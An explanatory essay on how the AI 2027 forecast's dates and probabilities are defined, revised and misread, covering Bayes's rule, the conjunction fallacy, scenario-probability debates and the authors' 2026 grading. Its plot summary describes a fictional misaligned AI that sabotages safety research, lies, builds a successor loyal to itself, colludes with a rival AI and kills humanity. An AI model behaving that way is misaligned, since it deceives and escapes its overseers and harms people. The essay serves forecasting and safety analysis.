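# How forecasters revise the probabilities in published AI scenarios: the case of AI 2027

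## The AI 2027 scenario and the forecasts published with it

AI 2027 is a forecast of AI progress written as a scenario, a detailed account of one possible future told as a sequence of dated events. The AI Futures Project, then a new nonprofit, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story runs from mid-2025 to about 2030 and follows AI systems that take over the work of AI research, pass human ability within a year, and then either escape human control or narrowly stay under it. The authors have revised their forecasts repeatedly since, at first towards later dates and then, in 2026, towards earlier ones. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Understanding these revisions requires knowing what the authors first published,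 which included much more than the story.

AI 2027 has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who broke with the company in 2024. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, who was finishing a degree at Harvard, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had posted a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he foresaw sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander announced AI 2027 in a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, and listed some of the earlier scenario's misses. Kokotajlo had dated the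 export controls to 2024 and AI's first win over humans at the board game Diplomacy to 2025, but both happened in 2022. He had also expected a surge of AI propaganda, which never came.

Lifland explained the motive for the new scenario in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50*. He thought that plenty of people said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. A concrete story also gives critics something specific to criticize. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and continued to the end, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, though they say they hope the events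 do not happen.

### The story and its two endings

In the scenario, AI agents in mid-2025 are clumsy and expensive. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, which stands for whichever firm is in the lead, builds the world's largest datacentres and trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress 50% faster with the help of Agent-1. China's leadership responds by pooling the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. A month later OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. By September it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers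 tried to give it. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their research, but no proof. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up a joint committee of officials and company managers, which has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins the trust of the company, the government and the military, and secretly bargains with its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart under cover of a peace deal. In mid-2030, the AI the two built together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

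In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. Researchers cut the links between the copies of Agent-4, catch it lying, shut it down, and build weaker models whose reasoning they can read in English. They develop these into an aligned superintelligence by April 2028. A small group of executives and officials controls it, and humanity survives, grows rich and begins to settle the solar system.

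AI 2027 follows a single story up to a vote, then splits into two endings that depend on how two people vote. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the other to show a more hopeful one.

### Story, side panel and supplements

The AI 2027 website presents forecasts in its narrative, in a panel of figures beside the text, and in a set of research supplements. The panel changes from chapter to chapter to show the state of the world at each chapter's date. The footnotes add more numbers, such as a forecast that mid-2025 agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. Among the supplements, the timelines forecast covers when AI will automate coding, and the takeoff forecast covers how fast AI will improve after that. Others cover compute (the computing power available for training and running AI), the goals that AI systems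 might acquire, and security against theft.

According to Lifland's account to AXRP, the compute forecast came early, and the team copied its figures into the story, where they are easy to adjust because little in the plot depends on them. For AI goals, the team listed hypotheses and gave the fictional AI the goals they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late. They helped the team space the milestones, but mostly they explained the reasoning behind dates already in the story. Moving the action to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little.

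Alexander had already said at the launch that lead author Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the stretch in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario. They kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change." The story is therefore a poor guide to what the authors believed about timing, even in April 2025, and its text stays the same when they revise their forecasts.

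### The milestones

Forecasting when AI will arrive requires defining what counts as arrival. The authors use a series of milestones, some of which they have changed.

The first milestone in 2025 was the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as AI that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead used the Automated Coder, which can replace a project's whole coding staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this milestone in terms of a choice between losing the engineers and losing the AI. That test drops the thirtyfold speed requirement and is easier to picture, but companies are unlikely to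 carry it out.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the race ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheap enough to run in many copies | March 2027 |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | none |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | August 2027 |
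| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | none |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

To get from AC to SAR, an AI needs what the authors call research taste, the judgement of which experiments to run and what to learn from them. An AI could write all of a laboratory's code and still lack it. The authors use TED-AI as their interpretation of the vaguer term AGI, artificial general intelligence. They have since added a numerical threshold for superintelligence, under which the AI must exceed the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

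In AI 2027, AI advances from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario's pace of progress in 2027 roughly their median guess. They think progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so a year's worth of events might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### Most likely year, median date and final judgement

A forecast of an arrival date spreads probability over many years, but a headline has room for only one number, and the choice of number matters a lot when the spread is lopsided. Lifland's own April 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder had a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. The range extends four years before the median and more than twenty years after it, because the superhuman coder could not arrive before the forecast was made, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for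 decades.

In an invented example with roughly this shape, a forecaster gives 12% to arrival by the end of 2026, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 8% to 2029 and 7% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 46% thinly over the decades after that. The modal, or most likely, year is 2027. The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%. The total is 47% at the end of 2029 and 54% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is an 85% chance that arrival will fall in some other year.

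The third term is the all-things-considered forecast, a forecaster's final judgement after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built two models to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work. With Lifland's inputs the medians were 2027 and 2028, but his final forecast was 2030 because he thought the models might be mistaken or missing something. Jurkovic went from 2027 in both models to 2028. Three professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch, who used only the second model, went from 2032 to 2033. All of these adjustments were towards later dates. The chart that summarises the forecasts assumes no catastrophe, no major disruption of supply chains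 and no slowdown by governments or AI companies, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown would give later dates than the chart shows.

The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario reports that, at publication, 2027 was roughly the authors' mode for the arrival of AGI and their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's gaps argument persuaded him. Lifland's median was 2031, a year after his date for the superhuman coder. Alexander, whose median was also later than the scenario's date, suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast.

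The authors first explained the difference between the mode and the medians in a footnote, which many readers missed, so they moved the explanation to the foreword in November 2025. Two months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they complained that the *Guardian* and other newspapers had compared the old modal year with the output of a new model that was run with median settings. This comparison overstates the change, because the mode was already earlier than the medians. The newspapers were careless, but the year in the scenario's title makes the mistake easy to make.

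### Bayes's rule

Probabilities like these ought to move when evidence comes in, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4: one part for the hypothesis, four parts against. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those before the evidence and the posterior odds those after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

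Alexander's one in five can serve as the prior probability that AI is developing at least as fast as in the story (the fast hypothesis) rather than more slowly (the slow hypothesis). The prior odds are then 1 to 4. If a new model has coding skills that were three times as probable under the fast hypothesis as under the slow one, multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/(3+4), or 43%. If the skills were instead three times as probable under the slow hypothesis, the odds would fall to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%.

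How much a result should change the odds between two hypotheses depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under each. A result with a 90% chance under one hypothesis and a 30% chance under the other should change the odds as much as one with chances of 3% and 1%. A result that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however much attention it gets.

Evidence also overlaps. If two benchmarks test much the same skill, a record on the first makes a record on the second likely under either hypothesis. The second record's likelihood ratio might then be only 1.2, which gives a probability of 47%. Multiplying by 3 again, as for the first record, would give odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. This overlap causes much of the difficulty in practice, since most measures of AI progress rise together.

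The same rule applies to a forecast spread over many years. The forecaster multiplies each year's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that year were the right one, then rescales the results to total 100%. In the invented forecast above, suppose that 2026 ends and the superhuman coder has not arrived. The forecaster sets the 12% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 to zero and scales the remaining 88% up to 100%. The chance of arrival in 2027 rises from 15% to 17%, and the median moves from 2030 to 2031.

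## What it means to give a scenario a probability

Alexander's one in five was his probability that AI would develop at least as fast as in the story. The probability of the story itself is far lower, because every event in it has to happen. To find the chance that several events all occur, a forecaster multiplies the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. No factor can exceed 1, so adding a detail can never raise the story's probability and nearly always lowers it.

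The table does this for six steps of the AI 2027 plot, assuming AI advances about as fast as in the story. The percentages are illustrative guesses, not the authors' figures.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of everything so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American model | 50% | 50% |
| The AI that takes over the research is misaligned | 60% | 30% |
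| The safety team finds signs of sabotage but no proof | 50% | 15% |
| Someone leaks the findings to a newspaper | 40% | 6% |
| A committee of officials and company managers decides what to do | 30% | 1.8% |
| The committee votes to continue | 60% | 1.1% |

None of these steps is far-fetched, but the chance that all six happen is about 1%. The story also puts the theft in February 2027 and the leak in October. If each of those dates has a 10% chance of being right, the chance of the whole sequence falls to about one in 9,000. The race ending continues for more than two years after the leak.

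Lifland told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that the AI 2027 team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, though some details were unlikely on their own. As he remembered it, they gave the particular goals of their fictional AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Filan added that whatever happens will include plenty of unlikely details. Even an accurate history of 2027 would therefore have looked very improbable if written in 2025. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1983 that a more detailed forecast can be more valuable despite being less likely to be right. For example, a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be worth more than one of 3% to 12%.

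### Why the likeliest events make an unlikely story

An author who tries to keep a scenario's probability up by choosing the most likely event at every point can leave out something that will probably happen, as Lifland explained to AXRP. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so this author would never include it. But the chance of getting through 24 months without it is 0.97^24, or 48%. The event therefore has a 52% chance of happening at least once, and a two-year scenario that omits it is probably wrong on that point.

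The problem gets much worse with more possible surprises. If there are ten such events, all independent, then two years contain 240 chances of 3% each, and a forecaster should expect about seven surprises. The chance of none is 0.07%, or roughly one in 1,500, so a story with no surprises is very unlike what will probably happen. It is still more probable than any other single story, because putting a particular event into a particular month replaces a factor of 97% with one of 3%.

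Scenario writers can draw events at random, according to their estimated probabilities, instead of always choosing the most likely one. The resulting story would have about the right number of shocks, but almost certainly not the ones that will happen. Lifland thought the team probably should have done more of this, though he recognized that critics could attack every unusual event.

### What can carry a probability

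A usable probability has to apply to something broader than the exact story in the text. The race ending can represent every future in which development continues despite warning signs and misaligned AI takes over, whether or not spies steal anything and whatever weapon the AI uses. The ending weight is the probability of this whole class of futures. It is the sum of the probabilities of the particular stories in the class, so it can be large even though each story is very unlikely.

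A probability for one of AI 2027's two endings means little until the forecaster specifies which futures count towards it. For example, the leading company might pause for two months and misaligned AI might take over anyway. Two forecasters with the same expectations will publish different probabilities if only one of them counts this future towards the race ending. The two endings also don't cover every possibility. AI might turn out aligned without anyone slowing down, or progress might stall, so the two probabilities need not add up to 100%.

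A slowdown also does not guarantee a good outcome. Lifland said the authors tried for a while to write a slowdown ending that would still go well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but they could not make the geopolitics realistic. In the published version, the company succeeds without having had time to be confident that it would.

Dates can carry probabilities too. A distribution such as Lifland's for the superhuman coder concerns one milestone and leaves the plot aside.

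A forecaster can also estimate how likely a branch is if events reach the fork. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a leading company will face a choice like OpenBrain's by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance that it would then race on. The chance of both is 12%. If fast progress leads the forecaster to raise the 20% to 40%, the chance of both doubles to 24%, even though the 60% hasn't changed. A headline saying that the risk of a race had doubled would be correct, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that a company facing the choice had become more likely to race.

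### The dispute over probabilities for scenarios

Many people who write scenarios professionally would refuse to give any of these numbers. Scenario planners write sets of stories to widen the range of futures that an organisation prepares for. A contributor to SMA who has used the method describes a form developed by Pierre Wack and the oil company Shell. The planner chooses two uncertainties, ideally independent, and writes a story for each of the four combinations of their extremes. Each story is possible, and the planner does not say which is most likely. According to *Comparing Political Futures*, which discusses scenarios in the study of world regions, this approach lets planners avoid the argument over whether social science can predict anything.

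The best-known dispute about giving scenarios probabilities concerned climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century, built with six computer models, and declined to call any of them the most likely. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* explains that some of the uncertainty comes from things the modellers left out because they did not know about them, and that nobody can quantify this uncertainty, even in principle.

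The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to leaving out probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, Schneider (2001) argued that to combat global warming, people must first assess how likely it is. A government deciding how much to spend on sea defences cannot do much with a range of outcomes without knowing whether the worst has a chance of one in three or one in a thousand. When scenarios come without probabilities, users also supply their own. In July 2001, climate modellers who needed a probability range for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely, a strong assumption that the people who built the scenarios had not made.

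Two of those builders, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), had replied to Schneider earlier that month in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. This position is strongest where the future depends on human choices. Emissions depend on decisions people have yet to make, some of them after reading the scenarios, and there is no record of similar centuries from which to count frequencies. An expert's percentage would be a guess that looks like a measurement, and readers might plan only for the scenario rated most likely.

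The lack of similar cases is not a strong reason to deny that a scenario can have a probability. Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) asks whether people who deny that unique events have probabilities believe that nuclear war was no more likely during the Cuban Missile Crisis than just after it. The post also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's point that this denial can be tested. Researchers can collect forecasts of many events that people call unique and check whether the events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

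Tetlock spent almost 20 years scoring experts' political and economic forecasts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. But some experts did reliably better than others. Tetlock called them foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, as opposed to hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes' probabilities were closer than the hedgehogs' to how often things actually happened. So such probabilities can be informative, but probably less than the experts who give them think.

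Climate research has since moved part of the way towards Schneider's position. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) still defines scenarios as having no likelihoods, but it allows for "conditional probabilistic futures", which rest on stated assumptions. A modeller can give the probability of some amount of warming if emissions follow a certain path, without giving the probability of that path. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014) present storylines and probability ranges as two main ways of handling uncertainty. Van Vuuren later worked with Ho, Budescu and colleagues on a study that asked experts to judge the likelihood of emissions scenarios. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019) reports that the experts did not think the scenarios equally likely.

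The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Refusing to give a probability makes sense for one detailed storyline, but much less so for a class of futures or a date. The case for probabilities looks stronger for AI 2027 than it did for emissions, because its authors were trying to predict. But the objection about human choices still applies. Which of the two endings happens depends on a decision by officials and executives, some of whom may have read the story. J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025. A forecaster who gives a probability to the race ending has to allow for how the forecast itself may affect that decision.

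### What a story does to the estimate

A forecaster who has defined the class properly must still judge how likely it is, and experiments suggest that stories push this judgement upwards. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, since the suspension happens whenever both do. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by large factors) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

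Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They found a smaller effect among 245 students in Canada, who gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. Their explanation is that a cause makes its effect easy to believe. People sense that a rupture would be likely after an invasion, and this raises their estimate of both happening.

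On a more charitable reading of the Istanbul result, the longer question showed some analysts a way in which relations might collapse. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and an analyst who had not thought of Poland could reasonably give a higher estimate after reading about it. But this would mean the other group's estimate was too low because its members had not imagined that possibility. On both readings, the probability depends on which story the forecaster happens to have heard.

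The kinder reading can't explain the results when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave the higher figure to the second. When students instead estimated how many men out of 100 fit each description, 25% made the error. The share was 11% among those who also estimated first how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster can use both methods by asking in how many of 100 futures the leading company would face OpenBrain's choice, and in how many of those it would race on.

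Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but did not change their predictions of the team's record. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference, so the effect seems to have come from how easily they could imagine it rather than from any reasons they came up with.

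Tetlock's results are closer to the case of AI 2027, because the forecasters were experts and the stories had branches. He asked some of them to work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into more specific paths, combining election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony, and asked for a probability for each path. The total rose to an average of 158%. Collins reports that it was 209% for the foxes.

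After splitting an outcome into several paths, forecasters usually scale their numbers back to 100%, but the outcome they split can still end up with too high a probability. In an invented example, an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays whole and a 30% chance that it breaks up. The expert then splits the break-up into several vivid paths and gives them 88% in all, but leaves the chance that Canada stays whole at 70%. The total is now 158%, so scaling back to 100% makes the chance of a break-up 88/158, or 56%. That is almost double the original 30%, though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

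Tetlock's scenario exercise made the forecasts less accurate. He also ran it on the future of the Japanese economy, and the economist Bryan Caplan, summarising the results for Econlib (2006), notes that it led people to raise their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. The foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs, who mostly went back to their old numbers. In a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte says that more detailed scenarios inflate probabilities more, and that the effect is larger for stories of change than for stories in which things stay as they are. LeCompte calls the evidence of lost accuracy limited.

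AI 2027 has most of the features that Tetlock found troublesome. It is a detailed story of drastic change, written by experts who had spent more than a year imagining it. According to Tversky and Kahneman, scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. Readers may therefore underrate the many ways AI progress could disappoint, none of which makes as good a story as Agent-4. However, Kokotajlo's median moved later while the team was writing, which suggests that the story had not carried him away. The experiments give a reason to distrust a probability that someone formed by reading or writing the scenario, but they don't show how much to adjust it.

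### The newspapers in January 2026

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from sound numbers by comparing two of different kinds. After the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Irish Examiner*, reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction of doom. The *Irish Examiner*'s *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasts fully autonomous coding in 2027 with a new forecast of the early 2030s, and gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. A reader who compares 2034 with the year in the scenario's title will make this mistake and see a delay of seven years.

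The authors complained about this comparison between their old modal year and a single run of the new model with every input at its median value. Such a run may not even match the model's own median, which comes from running it many times with randomly drawn inputs. Suppose AI has to clear two independent obstacles in parallel, and each is equally likely to take two, four or eight years. If both take their median of four years, AI arrives in four years. But the chance that both take four years or less is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, so the median arrival is eight years away.

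The newspapers also mixed up the forecasters. The model's website opened with Lifland's inputs, as a note on the page explained, but the reports presented the resulting dates as the view of Kokotajlo, whose own dates were earlier. The AI Futures Project's correction lists both men's median forecasts for AGI over several years. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the project assumes, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

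The newspapers correctly reported that the team's timelines had lengthened, but they got the size of the change wrong. The *Irish Examiner* had the information to describe it more accurately. It mentions that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected later dates, and it quotes Kokotajlo's summary that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still".

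The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison wrong but "tricky", and admitted that it had not reported its new modal year or its old medians very prominently. Journalists would have had to look for those figures to compare mode with mode or median with median. The correction lists the modal year, the median date and the median-input date in separate columns, and the project changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs.

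## Grading the scenario against events and rescaling its dates

The AI Futures Project's simplest way of revising the dates in AI 2027 is to compare the scenario's pace with that of real events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method in four steps. First, a forecaster writes a concrete account of how they think the future will go. Second, they wait a while. Third, they check whether events are roughly following the account and, if so, estimate how fast events are moving compared with it. Fourth, they speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast by the same factor.

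The third step is to estimate the pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story. At 1, real progress matches the story's schedule. At 0.5, or 50%, real progress takes two months to cover what the story covers in one. The last step is to divide each event's time after publication by the multiplier, so at 0.5 an event that the story puts 12 months after publication moves to 24 months after it.

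Rescaling the scenario's dates only makes sense if roughly the same events happen in roughly the same order. If AI turned out to be useless for research, changing the dates would not make a scenario about AI automating research accurate. The grading therefore covers the scenario's events as well as its numbers.

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about one month behind. The scenario had covered five months by the end of August, and those events took six months to happen, so progress ran at 83% of the scenario's pace. At that rate the delay would grow, and an event that the scenario dates to January 2027 would happen about four months late.

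### The February 2026 grading

The authors published their own grading of AI 2027 in February 2026, covering events up to the end of 2025. They estimated that the quantitative measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace overall, and judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | Well behind |
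| Coding time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 or 0.66 times the expected pace, depending on the curve | On pace or behind |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) | Behind |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising from a level the authors later thought too high | By late 2025, about the level they had assumed for early 2025 | Behind |
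| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The coding time horizon is the length of coding task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, where length is the time the task takes a human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the measurements. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it.

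The scenario was furthest off on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise by 13 percentage points and the actual rise was 2.5. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated 2025 progress on this benchmark. The grade for compute is the least certain because companies reveal so little about training. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they could not rule it out.

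The scenario's qualitative predictions held up better than its quantitative ones. In the scenario, companies in mid-2025 advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and it too struggled to find users. Coding agents did much better, as they do in the scenario. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $500 million. The authors had also predicted that a lot of work would go through Slack or Teams, but they did not see this happen.

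The authors also recorded some misses. The story's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the authors now put the real lead at zero to two months. The story says chatbots will no longer misbehave as wildly as some did in 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors weren't sure whether to count this, because users had prompted some of it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that companies now seem to release their best coding models soon after building them, whereas the story suggests months of secret use. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. Another reader thought the grading was too generous on bioweapons. The authors had called that prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule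 out the need for the higher level.

Most of the successful predictions are weak evidence about the speed of AI progress. AI 2027 predicted that companies would train models to follow a written specification, but its authors concede that this was already true at publication, so the likelihood ratio between fast and slow progress is 1. Clumsy agents with few users were also about as likely in 2025 under slow progress as under fast. The qualitative grades do suggest that events are moving in the direction the scenario describes, which the method requires before anyone rescales the dates.

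### Stretching the dates

In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Counting from April 2025, the automation of coding comes after 21 months and superintelligence after 33. At a pace of 65%, these become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or June 2029

The AI Futures Project's range is late 2027 to mid-2029. January 2027 is a round date for the first milestone, since the story's superhuman coder arrives in March. Using March instead would give 35 months and a date of March 2028.

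The authors also expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would make progress slower than in the past until automated research made up for it. They adjusted for this with their quantitative model and got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their own forecasts were later still. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo also expected superintelligence about one year after full coding automation, half the time the adjusted dates imply.

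### How the scoring changes the answer

The 65% depends on how the authors average 15 separate predictions. They grouped the predictions into categories and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The gap arises because seven of the 15 concern compute, where reality was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred categories because they are less unsure about how much compute companies will have than about how capable it will make AI. That seems a good reason, and the choice lowered their own score. But it moves the dates a lot:

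| Pace | Source of the figure | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 58% | Lowest average over categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Overall estimate | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 results can therefore put the automation of coding almost a year earlier or later, before anyone disputes a single grade.

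The grade for the coding time horizon depends on which trajectory is used, because the curve the authors graphed at publication contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 0.66 times the pace on that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model they had actually built, chosen among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The authors say their newer model would have given a figure in between. The error matters because *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) calls the time-horizon trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation.

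The correction also left unclear what the story predicts next. For the end of 2026, the old model's trajectory has a time horizon of about three working weeks, while a trajectory that the authors fitted by hand to the story in the new model has about a year, around 17 times as long. A time horizon of two months would be well ahead of the first and far behind the second, though both are supposed to describe AI 2027. The method starts from a concrete trajectory, but the story doesn't supply one for time horizon, the most important measure.

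Uplift also looked slow because it was measured from a starting level that AI 2027's authors later decided was too high. They changed their minds after METR published a randomized trial of AI tools from early 2025, which found that experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use them. The trial came out after AI 2027. In an invented example, a forecaster believes that uplift is 1.30 in April and predicts 1.50 by December. The forecaster then learns that it was really 1.10 in April and reached 1.32 in December. Measured from the old starting point, uplift rose by 0.02 instead of the predicted 0.20, or 10% of the forecast pace. Measured from the corrected one, it rose by 0.22, slightly faster than forecast.

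The authors graded uplift against their uncorrected estimate of its starting level, and it scored 17%. They argue, reasonably, that uplift grew about as fast as they had expected but from a lower level. In the comments on the grading, the AI Futures Project said that grading this way was "arguably" unfairly harsh on the scenario. Still, the low level is a real shortfall, because a company that starts with less uplift will take longer to reach the amount it needs before AI transforms its research.

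### Whether the measures track real capability

A more basic objection is that most of the graded measures are only weakly related to what AI can do in real work. Benchmark scores and datacentre construction can keep close to schedule while AI barely speeds up research, and that speedup drives the plot of AI 2027. On this view, the 17% for uplift deserves much more attention than the 65% for all the measures together.

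Kokotajlo answered that revenue is closely tied to real-world capability, and that it rose above the scenario's figures after the February grading. Companies don't usually spend billions of dollars on AI just because it scores well on benchmarks. But Lifland and colleagues note in their August 2026 update that revenue can also grow because a company devotes more of its compute to serving customers or changes its profit margins. AI could also sell well to programmers and office workers while contributing little to AI research.

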